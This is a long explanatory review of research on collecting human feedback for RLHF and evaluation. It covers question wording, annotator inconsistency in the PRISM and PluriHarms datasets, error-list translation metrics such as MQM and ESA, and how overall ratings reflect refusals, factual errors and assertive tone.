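Anthropic changed its instructions because the old ones had rewarded behavior it did not want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing the question from the start so that people's answers suit the algorithm that will learn from them.

Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and practised controlling the vehicle before comparing any paths. The team then randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions:

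- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The second question was meant to make people compare the points collected along each path, called partial return. The third was meant to make them compare regret, the number of points lost along each path by not making the best possible decisions.

Partial return and regret can rank two paths differently, as in this invented example. Path A makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. Path B makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. A is two points ahead, but it ends six moves farther from the destination than B, so with no other coins on the map, it will finish four points behind. If heading straight for the destination is the best strategy, B has a regret of zero and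 A a regret of four.

The usual formula for preferences can use either partial return or regret. If one point in the game counts as one point in the formula, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time using partial return, but only about 2% using regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong quantity will misinterpret people's choices. For example, if people prefer B because it was the better decision, an algorithm based on partial return may infer that they dislike coins.

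The question about immediate outcomes moved people's answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount (*p* < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly. People already tended to judge paths by regret without prompting, so the question had less room to change their answers. With only nine people per question, one or two unusual participants could also have affected the results.

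The team also trained algorithms on the answers and checked how often they learned to play almost perfectly. Both targeted questions produced better results than the neutral one when the algorithm made the matching assumption. The team judged this from performance curves, without a significance test.

In a follow-up experiment with ten people per question, the team added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending people to consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the group's answers moved significantly towards regret. This unintended effect is a good reason to test a new question before using it on a large scale.

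Teaching people how to make the comparison had a stronger effect than rewording the question. In another experiment, the team trained ten people to compare partial returns and ten to compare regrets, and both groups followed the method they had learned more closely than an untrained group did. But getting people to match an algorithm's assumptions doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will perform well. The algorithm trained on the partial-return answers played worse than the one trained on the untrained group's answers.

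Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat wording as a tool because every algorithm of this kind has to assume something about how people turn their goals into choices. Researchers usually try to make that assumption more realistic. Changing the question can instead bring people's answers closer to the assumption, which may require fewer resources and allow a simpler algorithm. In the game, participants in every group knew the same scoring rules, and the question affected only which aspect of a path they reported, not their goals.

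That is harder to establish for chatbots, because annotators have no agreed scoring rules to learn. If a new question leads them to prefer shorter answers, it may have helped them express a preference they already had or given them a new one. Most chatbot training also compares single replies, for which partial return and regret differ little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their method to be more useful when AI systems carry out longer tasks.

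They also suggest collecting answers to several questions instead of looking for the single best question. In their lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad decision. An algorithm that learned only one of these would lack useful information.

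## The same annotator, the same content and different scores

An annotator's score can change even when the rating form doesn't. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two existing datasets by comparing the scores that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical content. They argue that developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should find out whether a score expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine many people's scores.

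### The two datasets

The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two answers to each later message. The average participant scored about 46 answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider makes each person's ratings somewhat noisy, because it takes more thought than picking a favorite.

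The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of requests rather than answers. One hundred people rated how harmful the same 150 requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The examples given for the two ends of the scale were a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and one about trafficking children for 100. A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. The team chose the final 150 mostly from the middle of that range, with at most two versions of any starting request.

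Neither the PRISM team nor the PluriHarms team had planned to show people the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats with software that scores how similar two texts are, where 1 means identical. They treated two texts as a matching pair if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called the pair inconsistent if one person's scores for the two texts differed by at least 15 points.

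In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, the search found only seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 comparisons across the 100 annotators. Of these, 240 (36%) were inconsistent. Some of the gaps were large. One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical language.

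### How many of the pairs were really repeats

In 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person had sent exactly the same message, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. In the other pairs, people gave different scores to different answers, as the slider is meant to let them do. Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the set to 44 pairs in which the same model gave the same answer to the same message. The scores in those pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often they do.

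At the same cut-off of 0.9, the appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs for PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent, while the main text reports 683 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues do not reconcile the two counts. The larger one may come from matching only the messages. Since participants scored up to four answers to each opening message, most of those pairs would then compare different answers. The inconsistent share stayed between 54% and 55% when the team moved the cut-off from 0.6 to 1, which fits this explanation.

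Ghafouri and colleagues treat the 44 exact repeats as ratings from different occasions, but some were probably made at the same time. One participant's message was "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", and the chatbot repeated it. Few people would type that sentence in two conversations, so it is more likely that the model produced the same text twice in one turn and the participant scored the two copies side by side, at 91 and 50. Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have scored one copy and left the other alone.

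The greeting's scores may also differ because the answers shown beside it differ. People see an opening answer next to those of other models, and a bland "Hi there!" may deserve a higher score beside three bad answers than beside three good ones.

The PluriHarms count has a different problem, because requests with a similarity of 0.7 can still differ in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs were not equivalent. In one of them, the first request asked how a school records students' grades and the second asked what personal details it records. The researchers considered the second more harmful, and annotators rated it 23 points more harmful on average, but they counted every gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. According to the more careful classification in the paper's appendix, annotators correctly gave the worse request a higher score in about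 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent.

That leaves three pairs to test the effect of wording:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

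Across the three pairs, 47 of 281 comparisons (17%) differed by more than 30 points. This is the paper's best evidence that wording matters, though even these pairs are arguably not equivalent. The first reactor request mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The second mentions maximising power output, which could come from a reckless plant manager. Both Goldman Sachs requests are harmless, but one is about the degrees that senior executives commonly hold and the other is about where the chief executive went to college.

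Li and colleagues also created the requests to differ in harm. Two versions of the same starting request could both end up in the final set, and some of the seven pairs may have arisen that way. The dataset's designers intended such pairs to receive different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with 15 participants. It included two pairs of harm requests with equivalent wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because an average shift of 17.7 points is difficult to produce if the other 13 people moved by less than 15. The survey also covered chatbot answers, and in the printed example the question changes while the item stays the same, as in the experiments on choosing and rejecting.

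### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow their explanation from research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy question twice, months apart, their two answers were almost unrelated on many issues. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later argued that people often do form a real judgment, but only when asked, and that they base it on whatever considerations come to mind. A person who thinks of different considerations the next day may give a different answer.

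The team derives four kinds of answer from this work, along with a way to detect each. The last column shows how they classified the 44 exact repeats in PRISM.

| Kind of answer | Proposed check | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Show the same item again later | 25 |
| Opinion built on the spot | Reword the item without changing its meaning | 14 |
| Fault of the form or the rating process | Look for illogical scores on clear-cut items, and compare how different groups use the question | 4 |
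| Genuine preference | See whether the answer passes the other checks | 1 |

How a developer should handle scores depends on what produced them. If annotators have no opinion, the developer should discard their scores or give them less weight. If annotators form their opinions on the spot, better questions may help. If the form confuses them, the developer should fix it. Asking how to represent people who disagree makes sense only when the scores reflect genuine preferences.

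The researchers put the greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100 in the first group because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. The second group includes a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored at 87 and 54. Someone could admire its balance at one time and resent its evasiveness at another. A participant who scored a reply that only echoed the question at 1 and 47 probably failed to read it properly at least once. The only genuine preference was about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement, and the researchers took its scores of 63 and 85 as a real view that had not yet settled. They selected only cases with large gaps for the table, so a fully settled preference couldn't appear in it.

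These labels are the researchers' interpretations. All 44 cases are repeats of the same item, so the rewording check wasn't used to label the 14 cases described as opinions built on the spot, even though that is its purpose. The researchers instead judged from the content whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, and treat the pattern as support for their categories. But they had already used generic content as a sign of a non-attitude. They correctly say that the type of content didn't dictate the label, but it clearly influenced it.

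Repeat and rewording checks cannot detect a stable misunderstanding. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators and comparing groups statistically to find such cases.

### Whether unreliable annotators flag too much or too little

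In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If the lower ratings reflect lower reliability, a developer who treats all annotators alike will miss some harmful requests. According to the main text, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of the requests.

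The appendix suggests a smaller effect. The team repeatedly drew panels of five annotators, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority labels. Panels from the more consistent half gave a different label from panels of all annotators on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11 requests. Together that makes 28, or 18.7% of the requests, which may be where the figure in the main text comes from. The team didn't report what happens if the annotators are split at random. Small panels disagree about borderline requests anyway, and PluriHarms consists largely of them.

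A more serious difficulty is that "inconsistency" here refers to variation in an annotator's scores across different requests on the same theme, not across repeats of the same request. The team sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

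But the requests within a theme are supposed to differ in harm. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about fraud, from mild to severe. A strict annotator gives them 80, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and a lenient one gives 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. Both put the requests in a sensible order, and each might repeat their scores next week. The variance is 56 for the strict annotator and 1,064 for the lenient one. If random sets of either annotator's scores have an average variance of 1,000, the ratios are about 0.06 and 1.06. The strict annotator looks very consistent and the lenient one looks random, although the lenient one has only made finer distinctions.

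The negative correlation may therefore come partly from the measure. The top of the scale limits how high strict annotators can score, so their scores within a dangerous theme bunch together. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that unreliable labels are mostly false alarms, but it is weak evidence that they are mostly misses. Purely random errors can raise or lower the flag rate. If annotators toss a coin on 10% of items and label the rest correctly, they flag 14% of items when 10% deserve a flag, and 86% when 90% do.

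Removing unreliable annotators in advance would be difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' measured inconsistency. These scores also varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators.

### Inattention, random error and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues first address the objection that annotators weren't paying attention. PluriHarms excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and the remaining annotators could tell clearly harmless requests from clearly harmful ones. This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, but not a lapse on the ninetieth of 150 requests, which is an obvious explanation for a score of 0 on a dangerous reactor request. The low rate of large gaps on the Goldman Sachs requests is some evidence against lapses, because lapses should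 affect every subject. However, someone who is barely reading can still see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless. For PRISM, the team argues that inattention wouldn't produce different kinds of inconsistency on different content, but that pattern depends on the team's own labels.

Another objection is that reward models already allow for random error, which cancels out over many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that errors caused by wording are systematic, and that better models of error would have to include them. Their three equivalent pairs support both sides. For the requests about an app, more than a fifth of annotators changed their scores by over 30 points, but the two averages were only 1.1 points apart, so the errors did cancel. The errors did not cancel for the reactor requests, where the averages were 15 points apart.

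The team also addresses the objection that models trained on such data work well in practice. They suggest possible reasons, such as that the errors are harmless in ordinary use or that evaluations contain the same errors as the training data, but leave the question open. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, though a follow-up to PRISM provides some of the missing evidence. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had received extra training on the PRISM ratings. Participants picked a first answer from one of those two as the best in 60% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

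The PRISM ratings must therefore contain some information about what people like. Part of what they captured was a preference for length, since the two models gave longer answers and their advantage shrank when the researchers adjusted for length. Training one of the models on each participant's own ratings as well as everyone's helped very little. This could mean that individual ratings are too noisy to learn from, or that people's tastes in chatbots are fairly similar.

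PRISM-X also measured how well people agree with themselves over a few minutes. After each set of four conversations, participants both ranked and scored them. The two methods produced the same favorite in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. So in almost a third of trials, a person's favorite among the same conversations depended on whether they were ranking or scoring. Yet across all participants, the rankings and scores put the four models in the same order. Hundreds of people can give a usable comparison of systems even when their individual judgments are unreliable.

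General opinions may be more stable than individual scores. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is an easy test to pass, because people readily agree with their own words, and 47% edited the text when given the chance. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to detect 91% of the cases in which the researcher had secretly swapped their preference between texts. Those who missed a swap may have had a real preference and forgotten it, but it was evidently not a strong one.

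The last objection is cost, and the team's answer is mostly convincing. They propose repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. In their example, a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would pay $250 for 500 repeats, on top of $5,000. They estimate that adding reworded items would bring the total overhead to 15 to 25%, and that a full study with a second session and interviews would add at least 50%. They say it is still unknown whether discarding or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

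Repeating 5% of items suits projects in which each annotator rates many items. Ghafouri and colleagues say it takes 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one person's consistency, so at that rate each person has to rate 300 to 400 items. The five annotators in their example rate 2,000 each, which is more than enough, but a PRISM participant who scored 46 answers would have seen about two repeats. A project like PRISM could pool the repeats to estimate how noisy its ratings are overall, but it would have too few per person to judge each participant's consistency.

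## Error lists compared with overall ratings

A single score doesn't show what an annotator noticed. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer 60 out of 100 may have spotted a false claim, disliked the tone or had no particular reason. Developers can instead ask annotators to list an answer's faults, then calculate a score from the list. Machine translation researchers have used both methods for years and compared them on the same texts. Much of this work comes from WMT, a yearly conference where teams submit translation systems and people rate the results. Translations are easier to judge than open-ended chat because annotators can check each one against the original.

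### Adding up the errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tried replacing an overall score with a list of errors. They adapted the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, in which annotators highlight each error in a translation and give it a type and a severity. The main types are accuracy (including mistranslations and omissions), fluency (including grammar and spelling), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may mislead the reader, a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.

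MQM lets each project choose its own error types and weights. Freitag and colleagues used these:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Translation too garbled to list separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

The score for a segment (one or more sentences) is the sum of these weights. Annotators who see more than five errors mark only the worst five, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. The team averaged each segment's scores across annotators, then averaged the results across segments to get the system's score.

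Suppose a system translates the Spanish sentence "El tren de las nueve no sale los domingos" ("The nine o'clock train doesn't leave on Sundays") as "The nine o'clock train do not leave on Saturdays" and drops the full stop. "Saturdays" is a major mistranslation (5), "do" is a minor grammatical error (1) and the missing full stop is a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. If a second annotator overlooks the full stop and a third notices only the wrong day, their scores are 6 and 5, and the average of the three scores is 5.7.

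The MQM standard recommends a weight of 10 for major errors. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. Those are good statistical reasons, but they don't show that an error that misleads a reader is five times as bad as one that annoys them.

### Professionals and crowdworkers

The team tested MQM on translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation, using 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, including three by humans for English to German and two for Chinese to English. For each language pair, six professional translators listed errors, while six others gave overall scores from 0 to 6. Crowdworkers also gave scores from 0 to 6. WMT had already collected scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Crowdworkers gave those scores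 for Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators gave them for English to German.

The table shows where each method ranked the human translations among the ten versions.

| Human translation | WMT, 0–100 | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, heavily paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
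| English, first | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, second | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The professionals who listed errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Human translations into German averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 error points per segment, and the best machine averaged 2.02. The machines also ranked in a different order than they did on WMT's scores. One Chinese-to-English system was second on WMT's scores and ninth on MQM, and the two rankings were negatively correlated for that language pair.

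Professionals who gave only an overall score ranked the systems almost the same way as those who listed errors, as the third column of ranks shows. For translations into German, only one pair of neighbouring systems changed places. For translations into English, the only difference was that two systems tied on the overall scores. Most of the change from WMT's ranking therefore seems to have come not from the error lists but from who did the rating, or from other differences in procedure. For example, WMT's crowdworkers compared the English translations with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

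Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to check, which would explain the low rank of the paraphrased version. They add that annotators who must highlight an error are less likely to penalise a translation just for being unusual. This is plausible, but the professionals who didn't have to highlight anything also ranked the paraphrase third.

The team also argues that MQM separates similar systems better. In their example, two Chinese-to-English systems were 0.04 points apart on the professionals' overall scores but, according to the published averages, 0.29 apart on MQM. However, the scales have different lengths, so these gaps can't be compared directly. The gap was 9% of the distance between the best and worst of the ten versions on overall scores, and 12% on MQM. The lower-ranked human translation led the best machine by 58% of that distance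 on both scales.

Annotators differed in strictness. For translations into English, the most lenient MQM annotator gave an average of 3.50 error points per segment and the strictest gave 6.27. That gap is larger than the one between the best human translation and the worst machine translation. Some of it may be because annotators rated different documents. But each annotator rated all ten versions of a document, so a strict annotator raised every system's error score and should have had little effect on the ranking.

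### The limit at zero errors

When scores are based on error counts, no translation can score better than one without errors. Suppose a hotel's original slogan rhymes. One translation gives the meaning correctly but doesn't rhyme, and another rhymes but leaves out an unimportant adjective. If annotators mark only the omission, the first translation has no errors and the second has one. The first therefore ranks higher, although the hotel would almost certainly prefer the second.

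An annotator could mark the lost rhyme as a stylistic error. Designers can cover many merits in an error list by counting their absence as an error, but they have to think of those merits in advance. They also have to decide how good an output must be to not count as defective.

*Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) draws a similar distinction in its taxonomy of 114 criteria for evaluating language systems. For "correctness" criteria such as spelling, the best possible output is one with no errors, but for "goodness" criteria such as how humanlike a text is, it is usually impossible to say in general what the best output would be.

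Human translators may already lose points for trying to improve a text. In the data from Freitag and colleagues, they did better than machines on most types of error but worse on additions, meaning content that isn't in the original. In translations into English, humans lost 0.110 points per segment for additions, while machines lost 0.025. The researchers suspect that translators added words to make sentences more fluent. Better flow might prevent a penalty for awkward style, but it can't raise the score any further.

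The limit matters more as systems improve, because more translations reach it. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30.8% of the MQM ratings in a set of English-to-German translations from 2023 listed no errors. When other people gave overall scores, only 5.2% of their ratings were a perfect 100. Overall scores can therefore distinguish between translations with no listed errors, though some of those distinctions are surely noise.

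### An overall score after the errors

Kocmi and colleagues proposed combining the two methods in Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators highlight errors and mark each as major or minor, but don't choose a type. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the highlighted errors still in view. The researchers expect this score to be more reliable because the annotator has just looked closely for problems.

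The researchers had two reasons not to calculate the score from the errors. If one passage is twice as long as another and equally flawed, its error total is twice as high, although its quality is the same. Annotators may also need two marks for one mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a system chose the wrong German verb for "enter", which also made the auxiliary verb wrong.

The team tested ESA on 12 translation systems and one human translation from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Eight bilingual annotators and a separate group of ten translators used ESA, while ten annotators with MQM experience used MQM. The team judged the resulting rankings against WMT's own MQM ratings of the same translations.

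| Result | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Time per paragraph (average of annotators' medians) | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM ratings | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Correlation between different groups' scores | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation between the same annotators' scores two months apart | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Both methods put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the standard order. This is a good result for ESA because the standard order came from MQM ratings and so probably favored MQM. ESA was also faster, and MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage, so ESA cost about a third as much per paragraph.

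The evidence on agreement is weaker. The paper says that ESA did better on every measure, but its own table shows that annotators agreed with their own earlier ratings more under MQM (0.207) than under ESA (0.149) on Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of scores. The comparison between groups is also biased toward ESA, because the two sets of MQM ratings were collected with different software and with the documents in a different order.

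Groups differed widely in how many errors they marked. WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM annotators marked 0.53 on the same translations. The two ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00. The two MQM groups used essentially the same method, but their counts differed more than sixfold, a far larger gap than Kern and colleagues found between layouts. Even so, the two MQM groups ranked nearly all pairs of systems in the same order. A developer can learn very little from an average of half an error per segment without another system to compare it with.

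Dropping error types also loses less information than it might seem. When MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping error only 29.3% of the time, and gave an overlapping error the same type only 18.9% of the time. One annotator's classification of a single error is therefore unreliable. Types are more useful when counted across many errors. Freitag and colleagues found, for example, that mistranslations accounted for most of the major errors. Kocmi and colleagues accept that ESA doesn't provide this breakdown, and say that its purpose is evaluation, not diagnosis.

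ESA's overall scores contained information that its error marks did not. When the team ranked systems by applying MQM-style weights to the marks instead of using the scores, the ranking matched the standard less closely. Annotators may have given credit for merits in their scores, but they may also have judged how serious errors were more finely than "major" and "minor" allow.

An attention check illustrates the second possibility. The team replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators highlighted these words in only 56% of cases, compared with 76% for MQM annotators, but ESA annotators gave the damaged translation a lower overall score than the original in 86% of cases. Evidently, they often noticed a problem without marking it. An overall score can therefore reflect faults that are missing from the error list, as well as merits.

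### Several translations on one screen

WMT has since made ESA its main method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a human evaluation of 15 language pairs, 13 with ESA and two with MQM. Researchers continue to develop variants, such as RATE, a 2025 method described in *Beyond Prompts* (2026). RATE has five levels of severity and divides errors only into those that affect meaning and those that don't. Annotators also give separate accuracy and fluency scores, but RATE's overall score is calculated from the severity of the errors.

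For 2026, WMT chose a "contrastive" version of ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text together (WMT, 2026). In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it with professional translators, using nine system translations and one human translation from English to Japanese. The researchers varied how many translations appeared on the screen.

| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Human translation's score | Its rank out of ten |
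|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 1.9 | 75.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 1.3 | 81.2 | 4 (tied) |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 1.5 | 81.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 1.6 | 81.1 | 3 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, because doing so cut the time per segment by 31% and reduced the average difference between annotators' scores from 20 points to 17.

Finding a mistake in one translation may help annotators find mistakes in the others. But annotators marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations, and all ten translations scored higher when shown in threes than when shown alone. Annotators may have dropped some false alarms after seeing that other translations had made the same choice, or they may have missed more real errors. It is hard to know which without an answer key.

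The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation on the screen and third when they saw three, so the layout may have affected the ranking as well as the scores. The two systems it overtook had beaten it by 1.0 points or less, and it then beat both by more than 2 points. These differences are small and based on 97 segments, and the published ranking has no significance test for the change. Two other systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, scored higher than the human translation in all four layouts. Professional raters put human translations first in 2021 but no longer always do, although the languages and the method are different.

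The team also found that a translation's score was slightly but consistently lower when a stronger translation was on the same screen, as in Martin's Mother Teresa example. Over a whole evaluation, shuffling the translations should spread this effect across systems. WMT's plan to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation proceeds makes that harder, because the remaining systems will increasingly be shown with strong ones.

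A smaller test by Zouhar and colleagues compared the original ESA with their revised version while showing one translation at a time. The revised form had clearer guidelines, a more detailed tutorial and a scale with written descriptions. Annotators using it marked 3.5 errors per segment, compared with 2.8 on the original, and took about 11% longer. Their scores agreed more closely. The instructions therefore affected how many errors even professionals marked, although both forms asked for errors of the same two severities.

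### Starting from someone else's marks

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) proposes a collaborative form of MQM in which annotators revise existing error marks. Because they don't have to find every error themselves, they can spend more time looking for those an earlier reader missed, which could matter a good deal when two groups' counts differ sixfold.

Annotators may accept marks they wouldn't have made themselves. Highlighting a word draws attention to it and implies that something is wrong with it, just as asking about "the" broken headlight in Loftus's experiment implied that there was one. Leaving a mark in place also usually takes less work than changing it, and effort affected corrections in Beck's experiment with AI-generated labels.

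A developer could measure this by adding some false marks and removing some correct ones before the second annotator sees the page. If annotators restore most of the removed marks but leave most of the false ones, revision will make the list longer without making it much more accurate. Measuring agreement between the first and second versions wouldn't reveal the problem, because an annotator who copies the first version also agrees with it.

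### Errors and overall scores for AI answers

Someone who knows both languages can usually see translation errors. Checking a chatbot's factual claims can take much longer, and an annotator who gives only an overall score may not bother. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well overall scores reflect particular faults. The systems they used are now old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

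The study used 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or gave step-by-step instructions. Some came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts supplied with the datasets. Crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, covering harm, language errors, claims or offers beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, needless refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresentation of the material in the request, and self-contradiction. Different crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The groups were separate so that answering the ten questions could not influence anyone's overall score.

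The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the overall scores from the faults:

predicted score = baseline − (*w*₁ × refusal + *w*₂ × factual error + …).

Each fault counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its weight, *w*, is the number of points it takes off the predicted score. The weights were fitted with lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero if the fault adds little to the prediction.

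Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations also lowered it, but by much less. Training a model on these scores would therefore discourage refusing much more clearly than making things up. The dislike of refusals contrasts with Anthropic's early harmlessness comparisons, in which crowdworkers rewarded evasion.

Six of the ten faults affected the overall scores. The other four each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so their zero weights aren't evidence that annotators ignored them. Harm was one of these four, so we can't tell from the study how dangerous answers affect overall scores.

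Factual errors may have had a small weight because annotators didn't care about them much, or because they didn't notice them. Mistakes in the error flags could also have made the weight too small. Suppose 20% of answers contain a factual error, and each error lowers the overall score by one point. The people flagging errors catch half of them and wrongly flag 10% of the correct answers. About 56% of the flagged answers then contain an error, as do 12% of the others. The average scores of the two sets differ by only 0.43 points, so a factual error appears to matter less than half as much as it does. The annotators in the study agreed less on factual errors (0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect) than on refusals (0.94), so mistakes in the flags probably explain part of the difference in weights.

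Annotators' general impression of an answer also affected which errors they reported. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly scored it lower than the other answer over 97% of the time, and flagged it as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in these misplaced answers, even though appearing under the wrong request doesn't make an answer false or contradictory. The researchers suspect that annotators quickly decided the answer was bad and then expected to find other things wrong with it. Annotators' responses to the ten separate questions are therefore not necessarily independent.

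### Confident answers

A second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. For the 1,500 answers collected, one group again gave overall scores and another flagged errors, while a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

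A model that changes its tone may also make more or fewer mistakes, so the team checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. They call these labels "expert" but acknowledge that they aren't strictly unbiased.

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers found. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. If the researchers were right, a developer relying on the crowdworkers' reports would have wrongly concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

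These results leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the models were told to be cautious. The team removed them because the other questions are hard to answer about a refusal, and it reports that including them doesn't change the conclusions much.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores, because good answers may sound more confident. The hidden instructions provide somewhat better evidence of an effect. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than normal answers, and cautious answers scored lowest, but the instructions may have changed the answers' content as well as their tone.

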